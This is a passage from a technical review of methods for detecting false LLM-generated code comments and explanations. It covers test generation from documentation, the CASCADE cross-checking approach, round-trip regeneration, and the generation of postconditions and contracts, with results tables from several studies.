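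At least half of StarCoder's comments contained a false statement, as did about a third of GPT-3's and a fifth of GPT-4's. The prompt may have raised these rates. According to the paper's *Supplementary Material* (2024), the prompt asked for a detailed comment covering all of the code's functionality, and a comment with more statements is more likely to include a false one.

The second author independently labelled some of the comments, and the first and second authors then settled the final labels together. The first author's original labels matched the final ones in 87% of these cases. Because the first author had a say in the final labels, this figure doesn't measure agreement between independent raters, but it suggests that discussion would have changed about one in eight of the labels that the first author assigned alone. The later experiments mainly used GPT-3's comments, and included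 only the 141 that the researchers could label unambiguously.

### Which errors a test can expose

The researchers sorted nearly all of GPT-3's inaccurate comments into four types:

| Type of error | Example | Can a test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intent | The comment allows every compression method in a list, but the developers' comment says that only four are supported. | Rarely, because the code doesn't show what the developers intended |
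| Wrong reference | The comment mentions a method called `addOption`, which doesn't exist. | Not in this pipeline |
| Missing context | The comment says that a returned object includes its location in the source code, but the object has no such data. | Often |
| Misread code | The comment says that the method throws an exception if a parameter isn't positive, but it returns `NaN` ("not a number"). | Often |

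The last two types were more common. Two other comments fit none of the four types because GPT-3 had described an example from the prompt instead of the method. Tests are especially useful for errors of missing context, since running a method also runs every method it calls. A judge that reads only the method has to guess what the called methods do. Missing information about other code caused about a third of the false acceptances that Crupi and colleagues checked by hand.

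A wrong reference could be easy to catch, because a test that calls `addOption` won't compile. But the pipeline discards tests that don't compile, since most compilation errors are unrelated to the comment. Misstating the developers' intent matters less for a mutation score, which depends on what the program does.

### Nine detectors that failed

Before testing their own method, Kang and colleagues tried nine existing ones on the 141 comments. One used Li and Shin's yes-or-no consistency prompt with GPT-3, and another added step-by-step reasoning to that prompt.

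| Detector | How it works | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with reasoning | asks a model directly | 0.17 |
| SentenceBERT | measures similarity to the human-written comment | 0.18 |
| Deep-JIT | trained to find inconsistent comments | 0.21 |
| GPT-3, verdict only | asks a model directly | 0.25 |
| CodeBERT | measures similarity between comment and code | 0.25 |
| BLEU | measures similarity to the human-written comment | 0.39 |
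| CodeT5 | measures similarity between comment and code | 0.67 |
| DocChecker | trained to find inconsistent comments | 0.74 |
| CID | built to find wrong chatbot answers | 0.75 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large between accurate and inaccurate comments if the detector's output were unrelated to accuracy. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and no detector came close. BLEU and SentenceBERT failed even though they had a correct human-written comment to compare with. Changing one critical word can make a comment false while leaving it almost as similar to the correct one.

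A weak relationship could still exist, because 141 comments are too few to rule one out. The two GPT-3 results are also weak evidence about current LLM judges, since Jin and Chen's newer models did far better than chance on a similar question about short programs. The trained detectors may have done poorly because of bad data, as *CCISolver* later found many wrong labels in the existing datasets. But *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose detectors still did much worse than a purpose-built method on 1,756 labelled explanations of bug fixes.

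### From a comment to a set of tests

Document testing has five steps:

1. Collect the method's signature (its name and parameters), the name of its class, the code that constructs objects of that class, and existing tests that use the method or class.
2. Give a model the comment and the signature. Ask it to list every testable property in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]", each with a supporting passage copied word for word from the comment.
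3. For each property, ask for three tests that check this property and nothing else.
4. Insert the tests into the project's existing test files, compile them and run them.
5. Discard the tests that don't compile, and count how many of the others pass and fail.

A model that reads "returns the smallest element, or `None` if the heap is empty" should extract two properties, one for heaps with elements and one for empty heaps. It would then write six tests.

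The researchers removed parts of this set-up to see what each contributed. Every piece of background information increased the share of comments with at least one working test. Without the class information, the model often couldn't build the object it needed to call the method. Without a separate step for listing properties, it often wrote tests unrelated to the comment.

Some projects have no tests to use as examples. The researchers found that tests generated automatically by the program EvoSuite worked about as well. The model tended to copy the numbers and text in these tests, so the researchers first had to replace them with dummy values.

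### Why the prompt leaves out the method's body

The model that writes the tests never receives the code inside the method. If it did, it might write tests that match the code instead of the comment, and those tests would pass whether or not the comment was true.

Hossain, Taylor and Dwyer (2024), in *Doc2OracLL*, give an example from Joda-Time, a Java library for dates and times. According to its documentation, one method throws an exception if it doesn't recognise a time zone, but a bug made it return `null`. A test written from the code expected `null` and passed, while one written from the documentation alone expected the exception and failed, exposing the mismatch.

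Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens. They had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a fixed version, and ran every test on both versions. A test that passes only on the buggy version encodes the bug as correct behaviour, while one that passes only on the fixed version catches the bug.

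| What the prompt contained | Tests that pass only on the buggy version | Tests that pass only on the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Adding a description next to the buggy code hardly helped, but replacing the code with the description did. The models had written the descriptions from the buggy code, so some repeated the bug, and more reliable descriptions would probably have helped more. More capable models were no safer, since those that wrote more bug-catching tests from fixed code also tended to write more tests that asserted the buggy behavior when given the buggy code (correlation 0.90).

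A mutant is in effect a buggy version of the original program. If the model read the mutant's code before writing tests, it would tend to write tests that the mutant passes, and the adjudicator would wrongly accept the original's explanation as true of the mutant.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, reached a similar conclusion with older models. An oracle is the part of a test that states the expected result, and the oracles that models wrote mostly matched what the code did, not what it should have done. The models were also better at writing oracles than at judging whether given ones were correct, which gives some support for asking a model for tests instead of a verdict. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) still calls generating assertions that capture intended behaviour "a fundamental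 challenge".

### Passes minus weighted failures

Kang and colleagues combine the test results into a score using Bayes' rule, a formula for how much evidence should change a belief. The rule is simplest when written with odds. If a comment has probability *p* of being accurate, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of two-thirds means odds of 2.

Let p₁ be the probability that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and p₂ the probability that it passes if the comment is inaccurate. Each pass multiplies the odds by p₁/p₂, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). After n_p passes and n_f failures,

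new odds = old odds × (p₁/p₂)^n_p × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))^n_f

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The old odds are assumed to be the same for every comment, so they don't affect the ranking and can be dropped. Dividing what remains by log(p₁/p₂) gives

score = n_p − w × n_f, where w = log((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)) / log(p₁/p₂)

The paper prints the fraction for w upside down. The division preserves the ranking only if p₁ is greater than p₂, so the method assumes that accurate comments lead to passing tests more often than inaccurate ones do. It does not assume that the tests are perfect.

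Suppose tests pass 90% of the time for accurate comments and 60% of the time for inaccurate ones. Each pass multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 4, so w is about 3.4. If two-thirds of all comments are accurate, nine tests of one comment could turn out like this:

| Passes | Failures | Score | Probability that the comment is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9.0 | 99% |
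| 8 | 1 | 4.6 | 93% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.2 | 68% |
| 6 | 3 | −4.3 | 26% |

These probabilities are too extreme because the calculation treats every test as independent evidence. The three tests of a property all depend on the same reading of the comment. If the model misreads it, all three may fail, which divides the odds by 64 for a single mistake.

### Why failures deserve most of the weight

A comment counts as inaccurate if a single statement in it is false, so most of the tests written from an inaccurate comment may still pass. With three perfect tests for each claim, a comment with ten claims, one of them false, would get 27 passes and 3 failures, while an accurate comment with five claims would get 15 passes. If each failure subtracts w points, the inaccurate comment scores higher when w is 1 (24 to 15) but lower when w is 10 (−3 to 15).

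Kang and colleagues tried values of w from 0.01 to 100 and got the best results above 10. They used 100 for their main experiments. At that weight, the score practically ranks comments by their number of failures and uses passes only to break ties.

When the tests are imperfect, such a high weight puts long comments at a further disadvantage, because one wrong test cancels out 100 passes.

### Results

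Tests written from accurate comments passed significantly more often than tests written from inaccurate ones (p = 0.002). The difference was larger when the researchers excluded errors of intent and reference. They also excluded these errors from the rest of their analysis, so the only inaccurate comments in the main results are those that misdescribe behaviour.

Document testing's score had a ROC-AUC of about 0.67, which is the probability that a randomly chosen accurate comment scores higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. On StarCoder's comments, the ROC-AUC was slightly lower, at 0.63. CodeBERT had looked like the strongest alternative on GPT-3's comments, but its ROC-AUC fell to 0.35 on StarCoder's, so it usually ranked the inaccurate comment higher.

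An adjudicator also needs a cutoff. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, the researchers found that rejecting every comment below 0.8 would remove 46% of the inaccurate comments and keep 72% of the accurate ones. Applied to 200 accurate comments and 100 inaccurate ones, this cutoff would reject 56 accurate comments and only 46 inaccurate ones. About 27% of the remaining comments would be inaccurate, down from 33%. That is a small improvement for the loss of 56 good comments, and it may be optimistic because the cutoff comes from the same comments as the percentages. (A later section works out what these rates would mean for a training reward.)

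### Bad tests and missing tests

When document testing works, a developer can read the failed test and see which statement is false. An overall rating doesn't show this. For example, one comment said that a method in a charting library returns `null` if it doesn't recognise a column. The test looked up a column called "UnknownCol" and expected `null`, but the method threw an exception.

A bad test can cause a false rejection by failing even though the comment is true. Kang and colleagues describe two cases. In one, the tests tried to load a data file that didn't exist, so nearly all of them failed. In the other, a comment warned that a method was "no longer supported" and might be removed in a future version. The model took this to mean that the method does nothing, so it wrote a test to check that a value was not added. The test failed because the method still worked. Asking the model for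 a supporting quotation doesn't reliably prevent misreadings like this, because it can copy a passage accurately and still misunderstand it.

A missing test has the opposite effect. If no test uses an input on which the comment is wrong, every test passes and the adjudicator falsely accepts the comment. All three of these tests are meant to check that `get_min` returns the smallest element. The mutant is the one that returns `self.heap[-1]`:

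```python
h.heap = [1, 3, 2]
assert h.get_min() == 1   # passes on the original, fails on the mutant

h.heap = [5]
assert h.get_min() == 5   # passes on both

h.heap = [3, 1, 2]        # not a valid heap
assert h.get_min() == 1   # fails on both
```

The first test gives the right verdict on both programs. If the model wrote only the second test, the adjudicator would accept the explanation for the mutant as well. The third test breaks the rule that the smallest element comes first, so it fails on the original. An adjudicator that rejects after any failure would then give a good explanation a mutation score of zero. If the model writes more tests, it is less likely to miss a needed one but more likely to include a bad one. Discarding tests that don't compile can also cause a false acceptance if one of them contained the only witness input.

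### Running the same tests on every mutant

Kang and colleagues didn't mutate any code, but their method would extend easily to mutation scores. The model would write the tests once for each explanation, and a computer would run them on the original program and every mutant.

This would avoid an error that LLM judges are prone to: rejecting a true explanation just because the mutant's code looks different. An equivalent mutant passes every test that the original passes, as long as the tests give the same result each time and check only behaviour.

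But a test can also check more than the explanation states. Suppose the explanation is "returns an element of the heap". A model could guess from the name `get_min`, which is still in the prompt, that the method returns the smallest element, and write a test that expects 1 from `[1, 3, 2]`. This test passes on the original and fails on the `heap[-1]` mutant, so the vague explanation gets a point for a detail it doesn't include. Running the tests on the original wouldn't reveal the problem.

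Existing tests in the prompt could have the same effect, because they often contain the right answers. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 2.52% of the tests caught the bug even when the models were given neither the method's code nor a description, presumably because the models had worked out the intended behaviour from names and the rest of the class. For mutation scores, it would be safer to give the method a neutral name in the prompt and use example tests that only show how to build the object.

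### What later work changed

*METAMON* (2025) reverses the procedure. A conventional tool records the program's behaviour as tests, and an LLM judges whether that behaviour fits the documentation. Kiecker and colleagues stay closer to the original method, describing their test generation as loosely inspired by that of Kang and colleagues. However, when a test fails to compile, they give the model the error messages and up to three attempts to fix it, rather than discarding the test immediately.

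The results from Kiecker and colleagues also give some idea of how much a newer model helps. They had GPT-4.1 mini write tests for 71 methods, both from documentation that contained an error and from the version the developers later corrected. When they counted a single failing test as an error, they caught 59% of the wrong documentation and correctly accepted 63% of the corrected documentation. Kang and colleagues reported 46% and 72%, so the newer study caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. The studies used different data and different rules for rejection, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the model, but the newer model clearly still wrote many bad tests. To filter these out, Kiecker and colleagues also run each test on new code that the model generates from the documentation.

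## Tests cross-checked against regenerated code: CASCADE

Kiecker and colleagues designed CASCADE to filter out bad tests. It has a model write a new version of the method from the documentation alone, and counts a failure only if the new version passes the same test. They also asked the same model direct questions about the same methods, so executed tests can be compared with an LLM judge.

### From documentation to verdict

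CASCADE has four steps:

1. A model writes tests from the documentation, with the class's constructors, fields and other methods as background.
2. The tests run on the existing code. If they all pass, or the model can't get them to compile, CASCADE reports nothing.
3. If a test fails, the model receives the class with the method's body removed and writes a new body that follows the documentation.
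4. The same tests run on the new code.

The paper's main example is `startsWithAny`, a Java method that checks whether a string starts with any of several others. Its documentation said that the comparison ignored upper and lower case, but the code treats "HELLO" and "hello" as different. The mistake is hard to find by reading the method, because the comparison happens several calls deeper. Three tests show what can happen:

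```java
assertTrue(startsWithAny("HELLO World!", "hell"));
// fails on the existing code, passes on the new code

assertFalse(startsWithAny("Hello", "a"));
// passes on both

assertFalse(startsWithAny("Hello world!", "He", "world"));
// fails on both
```

The first test follows the documentation, so it exposes the error. The third test is wrong because it requires the string to start with every item in the list. Without the new code, an automated check couldn't tell these two failures apart.

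A test can have four outcomes:

| Existing code | New code | What it suggests | Average number per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | the code and documentation agree on this point | 5.9 |
| fail | fail | the test is probably bad | 2.0 |
| fail | pass | the documentation and code conflict | 0.4 |
| pass | fail | the new code is probably wrong | 0.3 |

CASCADE reports an inconsistency if at least one test goes from fail to pass and none goes from pass to fail. The second condition guards against new code that is badly wrong. If the new `startsWithAny` always returned `true`, it would pass the first test above but fail the second, which the existing code passes.

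A bad test can also trigger that second condition. The paper's own version of the third test uses a lower-case "h" and "he". It would pass on the existing code, which doesn't treat "Hello" as starting with "h", and fail on the new code, which does, though Kiecker and colleagues say it would fail on both. CASCADE would then discard its correct finding about `startsWithAny` because of one misreading by the model.

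### Errors that developers had fixed

To find real errors, Kiecker and colleagues searched 28 open-source Java projects for commits (recorded changes) that mentioned "Javadoc", Java's standard form of documentation. They read 4,474 of these commits by hand and kept methods where developers had changed only the documentation, to correct a false description. They excluded formatting changes, newly added documentation, and fixes to typos that hadn't changed the meaning. This left 107 methods, 71 of which they could still compile and run.

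Each of the 71 errors comes with its corrected version, so the core dataset has 142 cases. The researchers added 743 other documented methods from the same classes. They assumed that this documentation was right because nobody had changed it in the same commit, so those labels are less certain. The commits date from 2004 to 2024 and are public, so the model may have seen some of the corrections in training.

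### Executed tests and direct questions

For the direct questions, Kiecker and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, the same model that wrote CASCADE's tests and code. They asked it either whether the code and documentation were consistent or whether they were inconsistent, and showed it either the method alone or its whole class. They then combined the four answers by voting. In this table, recall is the share of errors caught, and specificity is the share of corrected versions not flagged.

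| Method | Precision | Specificity | Recall | Pair-wise fix precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consistent?", method only | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| "Inconsistent?", method only | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| "Consistent?", whole class | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| "Inconsistent?", whole class | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| At least one of the four flags an error | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
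| At least two | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| At least three | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| All four | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| CASCADE | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.87 |

Half of these cases are errors, so flagging at random would give a precision of about 0.50. None of the single questions was much more precise. CASCADE was right in 15 of its 17 reports, but it missed nearly four-fifths of the errors. Kiecker and colleagues chose this trade-off because developers tend to abandon tools that raise many false alarms.

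Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. When the researchers added enough correct documentation to reduce errors to 10% of the cases, CASCADE's precision fell to 0.39, and the single questions scored between 0.10 and 0.20. CASCADE remained almost as accurate on correct documentation, raising 31 false alarms across all 814 correct cases (about 4%), but there were still only 71 errors to find.

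### How the question changes the answer

On the balanced data, gpt-4.1-mini flagged about 89 of the 142 cases when asked "Are these consistent?" but 68 when asked "Is there an inconsistency?", although both questions should lead to the same verdict. With the whole class in the prompt, the numbers fell to 58 and 34.

Kiecker and colleagues read the model's explanations to see why. When asked about consistency, the model often objected to general style or missing details such as error handling, but when asked about an inconsistency, it tended to look for a specific wrong word or line. The second standard is closer to what a mutation score needs, since an omission doesn't make an explanation false.

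The effect doesn't hold for all of their data. The specificities they report on the larger dataset imply that the question about inconsistency caused more false alarms on the additional methods. With only the method in the prompt, the model flagged about 54% of these methods when asked about inconsistency and 40% when asked about consistency. With the whole class in the prompt, it flagged about 26% and 18%. Neither wording makes a judge reliably stricter, so anyone using such a judge would need to check both of its error rates on the kind of code it will evaluate.

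Changing the number of votes required mostly made the judge stricter or more lenient overall. When one vote was enough, the judge caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 68% of the corrected versions. When all four had to agree, the figures fell to 10% and 8%. The gap between the two rates never exceeded 13 points, compared with 18 for CASCADE. Four answers from one model are likely to share many of the same mistakes, which limits how much voting can help.

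Asking opposite questions can still be useful. *METAMON* had GPT-3.5 judge whether assertions recorded from mutated Java methods agreed with the original documentation. The model judged each assertion five times as written and five times in negated form, with "equals" changed to "does not equal". When only the original form was used, low scores identified wrong assertions no better than chance. When the negated form was included, assertions with low scores were nearly always wrong. At the most lenient cutoff, the method caught 48% of the wrong assertions with a precision of 0.72. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but any model used as a judge can be checked for self-contradiction in this way.

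### Pairs that differ in one correction

A judge can catch many errors without recognising what is wrong. DocChecker, one of the trained detectors that Kang and colleagues found ineffective, caught 96% of the errors in this dataset when given the documentation line by line, but every time it caught an error, it also flagged the corrected version.

Pair-wise fix precision reveals this. It is the share of caught errors for which the adjudicator also clears the corrected version. DocChecker's was 0 and CASCADE's was 0.87. The measure ignores errors that the adjudicator misses, so it needs to be combined with recall:

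pairs judged correctly = number of pairs × recall × pair-wise fix precision

CASCADE caught about 15 errors (71 × 0.21) and got both verdicts right on about 13 pairs (15 × 0.87). Doing the same calculation for the other methods, and including their false alarms, allows a fuller comparison. "Tests alone" means CASCADE without the new code.

| Method | Flags only the wrong version | Flags only the corrected version | Same verdict on both |
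|---|---|---|---|
| "Consistent?", method only | 12 | 7 | 52 |
| "Inconsistent?", method only | 14 | 6 | 51 |
| "Consistent?", whole class | 17 | 11 | 43 |
| "Inconsistent?", whole class | 13 | 7 | 51 |
| At least three of four votes | 18 | 9 | 44 |
| Tests alone | 22 | 8 | 41 |
| CASCADE | 13 | 0 | 58 |
| Coin flip | about 18 | about 18 | about 35 |

These counts may be off by one or two, because the paper's detailed results add up to 70 errors and 72 correct cases instead of 71 of each. The paper's text gives the three-vote rule a pair-wise fix precision of 0.92, which would mean 24 correct pairs, but the figure is 0.69 in both halves of its results table.

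Coin flips would get both verdicts right in a quarter of the pairs, or about 18. No single question got more than 17 pairs right, and CASCADE got only 13. But coin flips would also get about 18 pairs exactly backwards, while the judges got between 6 and 11 backwards. CASCADE got none backwards, so it was right all 13 times it gave the two versions different verdicts. In nearly all of the other 58 pairs, it reported no error in either version.

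Of the study's measures, this is the closest to an explanation's mutation score, which also depends on two verdicts about nearly identical material. If CASCADE's rates were the same for this task, it would seldom reject a good explanation of the original program, but an explanation that is false of 20 mutants would score only about four points.

The rates might not carry over to mutants, because the pairs in this dataset have the same code and different documentation, while mutants change the code and keep the same explanation. CASCADE generated a separate set of tests for each version of the documentation, so chance differences between the tests may account for some of the differences between its verdicts. A mutation score could use one set of tests for the original and every mutant. The errors may also differ in kind, since documentation can be wrong about a whole feature, while a mutant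 may differ from the original only on a few rare inputs.

Kiecker and colleagues did find some errors in code when they tried CASCADE on current open-source projects. One was in Bogus, a C# library that generates test data. A method that should return a random whole number between two limits crashed when the lower limit was very high:

```csharp
return Convert.ToUInt64(Double() * (max - min) + min);
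```

The code adds `min` before converting the result to a whole number, so rounding can push the sum past the largest number the type can hold. Moving one bracket, so that the conversion comes before the addition, would fix this. The change is about the size of a typical mutation, and CASCADE's tests exposed the bug by using high values of `min`.

### What the new code adds

To see what each part of CASCADE contributed, Kiecker and colleagues tested it on the balanced data with some of its checks removed.

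| Rule for reporting an error | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Specificity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test fails on the existing code | 41 | 27 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| A test also passes on the new code | 17 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| And no test goes from pass to fail | 15 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.21 |

Requiring the new code to pass removed 24 of the 27 false alarms, but also 24 of the 41 correct reports. Many of those 41 were probably right by luck. In 19 of them, the tests written from the corrected documentation also failed, which suggests that bad tests caused at least some of the failures. Still, the tests alone gave correct results for 22 pairs and the full version for only 13, so the extra checks caused errors on at least nine pairs that the tests alone had gotten right.

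The last check made little difference, removing one more false alarm and two more correct reports. The tests alone and the full version have about the same J, roughly 0.2, so the regenerated code is useful mainly where a false alarm is worse than a missed error, as it is on the original program in mutation scoring.

Kiecker and colleagues attribute most of the missed errors to tests that didn't compile and to behaviour that had no test. Those reasons can account for the 29 errors that the tests alone missed. CASCADE missed the other 26 because of its checks on the regenerated code.

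### Whether regenerated code is too noisy

Before CASCADE, *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) used regenerated code to evaluate explanations directly. A model describes a piece of code, the description replaces the code, and a model writes new code from the description. If the new code passes the project's unit tests, the description counts as good. A second run uses an uninformative comment, such as "TODO: Implement", in place of the description to measure how much the description contributed.

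Khatib and colleagues considered this approach for their study of summaries and rejected it. Their mutations often changed a single comparison or return value. They argued that a model rewriting a whole program from a summary would introduce other differences, which could hide whether the summary had captured the mutation.

Later results suggest that they were right to worry. In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026) had gpt-4.1-nano document 238 Python functions and then rewrite each one from its documentation and the rest of the file. Only 81 of the new functions (34%) gave the same test results as the originals, even though half of the originals were no more than nine lines long. When about two-thirds of the rewritten functions behave differently without any mutation, one changed operator would be hard to detect.

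Eghbali and colleagues also tried revising the documentation repeatedly. Each time, the model compared the new code with the original and added whatever was missing to the documentation. This raised the number of matches to 127, or 53%. Much of the original documentation had evidently left out details needed to reproduce the code, which contributed to the low figure along with the model's coding mistakes. A round trip of this kind penalises omissions as well as false statements, so it is a poor test of truth even if the model writes perfect code.

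CASCADE uses regenerated code differently. The verdict depends on how the existing code behaves in a test, and the new code only helps decide whether to trust that test. Suppose a model reads "returns the smallest element in the heap" and writes this:

```python
def get_min(self):
    return min(self.heap)
```

This version crashes on an empty heap, where the original returns `None`. A direct comparison on an empty heap would count this difference against the explanation, which doesn't mention empty heaps. In CASCADE, the difference matters only if a test uses an empty heap. A test that expects 1 from `[1, 3, 2]` fails on the `heap[-1]` mutant and passes on the new code, so CASCADE correctly reports that the explanation is false of the mutant.

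If the model also writes a test expecting `None` from an empty heap, the mutant passes it and the new code fails it. CASCADE then reports nothing, and the mutant survives because of an unrelated flaw in the new code. Flaws in the new code can no longer count as evidence against an explanation by themselves, but they can still hide a real contradiction. Khatib and colleagues' objection therefore applies more to CASCADE's recall than to its precision.

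False alarms can still occur when the tests and the new code share a mistake, which is fairly likely because the same model writes both from the same documentation. Kiecker and colleagues found that this caused both false alarms in the balanced data. In each case, the documentation left something unspecified, and the model made the same wrong assumption in the test and the code.

The problem was more common in current open-source projects, where the researchers mostly used an older model, gpt-4o-mini. In the nine projects for which they list results, 44 of CASCADE's 74 reports were false alarms, most of them caused by shared assumptions. The researchers considered 17 of the 30 real problems minor and reported the other 13 to developers, who have fixed 10.

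One of the 13 shows how an omission can look like an error. In RustQuant, a library for financial modelling, a method called `set_value` stored a new value and returned the difference between the new and old values. The documentation mentioned only that the method set a value. CASCADE's tests checked that it returned the new value, as such methods often do, and the regenerated code did so. The report was useful to the developers, who improved the documentation. For a mutation score, rejecting that documentation would be a false rejection, because nothing in it was untrue. Regenerating the code wouldn't have filtered out the bad test, because the model had guessed the same return value for both the test and the code.

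### Regenerating a description instead of code

A model can also work in the other direction, describing the code without seeing the explanation. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to formal specifications, which are precise, machine-checkable statements of what must be true. One model translated each specification into plain English without seeing the requirement it was meant to express, and a second model compared the translation with the requirement.

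The test included many harmless rewrites of correct specifications, so a judge couldn't succeed by rejecting everything that looked edited. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the average of the rates at which it accepted correct specifications and rejected incorrect ones was 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than when it judged directly, seeing the requirement and the specification together. Some of this gain came from a list of harmless rewrites in the prompt. When the prompt for direct judging included the same list, the gain was 4.2 to 6.0 points.

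The results for Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, are the most relevant to small mutations because many of the errors there were a changed number or a swap such as `<` for `<=`. Compared with the direct judge that had the list, the translation step lowered the share of incorrect statements rejected from 95.9% to 88.4% but raised the share of correct statements accepted from about 70% to about 87%. Translation therefore hid some small changes, which is consistent with Khatib and colleagues' argument, but it prevented more mistakes than it caused.

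The benefit also depended on the judge. In a version where the judge saw the specification as well as its translation, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over a direct question, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, gained only 0.6 to 3.9. In their comparison, Kiecker and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, for both methods. A stronger model would probably write better tests and code, but it might improve even more at answering the direct question, so CASCADE's lead over a single query may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

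## Claims turned into assertions, and behaviour shown to an LLM judge

Each CASCADE test uses a fixed input, so it can expose a false explanation only if the model happened to choose an input where the explanation is wrong. An assertion can avoid this limit by stating a property that every output should have. Once a model has written the assertion, a computer can check it on thousands of inputs.

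### The same assertion on different inputs

"Returns the smallest element in the heap" translates to `result == min(heap)`, where `result` is the value that `get_min` returned. "Returns an element of the heap" translates to `result in heap`. Here is how both assertions turn out on the original program and on the mutant that returns `self.heap[-1]`:

| Heap | Original returns | Mutant returns | `result == min(heap)` | `result in heap` |
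|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 3, 2]` | 1 | 2 | passes on the original, fails on the mutant | passes on both |
| `[1]` | 1 | 1 | passes on both | passes on both |
| `[3, 1, 2]` | 3 | 2 | fails on both | passes on both |
| `[]` | `None` | `None` | crashes on both | fails on both |

The witness input `[1, 3, 2]` gives the right verdict on both explanations. The assertion `result in heap` is true for both programs on every valid non-empty heap, as it should be, because the last element is in the heap too.

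The last two rows are false rejections. `[3, 1, 2]` isn't a valid heap, and an empty heap has no smallest element, so neither explanation applies to these inputs. A full translation therefore needs a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, as well as a postcondition, which states what must be true after the code runs.

### How nl2postcond measures an assertion

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) gave models a description of a function and asked for a postcondition, a task they called nl2postcond. They counted a postcondition as correct if the benchmark's reference program satisfied it on every test. For correct postconditions only, they measured completeness as the share of wrong programs that violated the postcondition on at least one test. An explanation's mutation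 score has the same structure, with the explanation in place of the postcondition.

Endres and colleagues argued that programs with one or two changed operators don't represent real bugs well, so instead of using ordinary mutants, they had GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions to each problem and another 200 with deliberate errors. They kept the programs that failed at least one test, but only one from each group that failed exactly the same tests. This left a median of 55 wrong programs per problem, none equivalent to the reference program.

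They used 164 short Python problems with an average of 775 tests each. GPT-4 did best, but its results depended on whether the prompt asked for a postcondition covering the whole function or only one aspect of it:

| What the prompt asked for | Correct postconditions | Wrong programs rejected | Unintended errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole function | 63% | 85% | 81% |
| One aspect | 77% | 52% | 40% |

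The last column excludes the programs that GPT-3.5 had broken on purpose, which were easier to reject. If an incorrect postcondition scores zero, a description would average roughly 0.54 from a single attempt with the first prompt (0.63 × 0.85) and 0.40 with the second. A perfect adjudicator would score most of these descriptions close to 1, because they specify the whole function.

Many postconditions were correct but weak. Endres and colleagues sorted 900 of the single-aspect ones by hand and found that 47.4% included a check on the result's type, such as `isinstance(result, int)`. Postconditions with these checks rejected an average of 27% of the wrong programs. Those that required part of the result to equal some expression rejected 89%, but only 17.5% of postconditions did this. For `get_min`, the `heap[-1]` mutant would pass a type check on any non-empty heap of integers.

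### Real faults

Endres and colleagues also tested postconditions on 525 real bugs from Defects4J. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the fixed version and failed at least one on the buggy version. GPT-4 and the much smaller StarChat model together caught 64 bugs, or 12.2%.

One of these bugs was in a method that wraps text. Its documentation gives `width` as the number of characters to display per line, and GPT-4 translated this into an assertion that no line is longer than `width`. The buggy version padded later lines incorrectly and made some of them too long.

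The benchmark's tests included some chosen because they trigger the bug, so the assertions were certain to run on an input that exposes it. The 12.2% therefore measures how good the assertions were, and a user who also had to find such inputs would probably catch fewer bugs.

GPT-4 caught 47 bugs when the prompt included the buggy code and 35 when it didn't. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that buggy code misleads models that write tests. The code may have helped partly because 73% of the assertions compiled with it, compared with 65% without it. For a mutation score, though, a model that sees the original code could write assertions about details the explanation leaves out.

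### Adding preconditions: NL2Contract

Missing preconditions cause little trouble when every test uses a valid input, but they matter much more when a tool searches for inputs by itself. In one problem from *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025), a function returns the largest prime factor of `n`, where `n` must be greater than 1 and not prime. A postcondition from nl2postcond passed all the tests, but the search tool CrossHair reported a bug at `n` = 1, an invalid input.

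Richter and Wehrheim therefore asked models for a contract, meaning preconditions and postconditions together. They called the task NL2Contract. The contract is a wrapper around the function. If an input breaks a precondition, the wrapper stops without reporting a fault, and only a broken postcondition counts as a violation. These are the results for GPT-5 (Chat):

| Measure | Postconditions only | Contracts |
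|---|---|---|
| Correct on the benchmark's tests | 86.6% | 89.0% |
| Sound: CrossHair finds no violation on the reference program | 13.0% | 81.1% |
| Wrong programs rejected | 11.3% | 73.0% |
| Real bugs found by CrossHair (of 31) | 3 | 14 |
| Real bugs found by random testing (of 31) | 6 | 8 |

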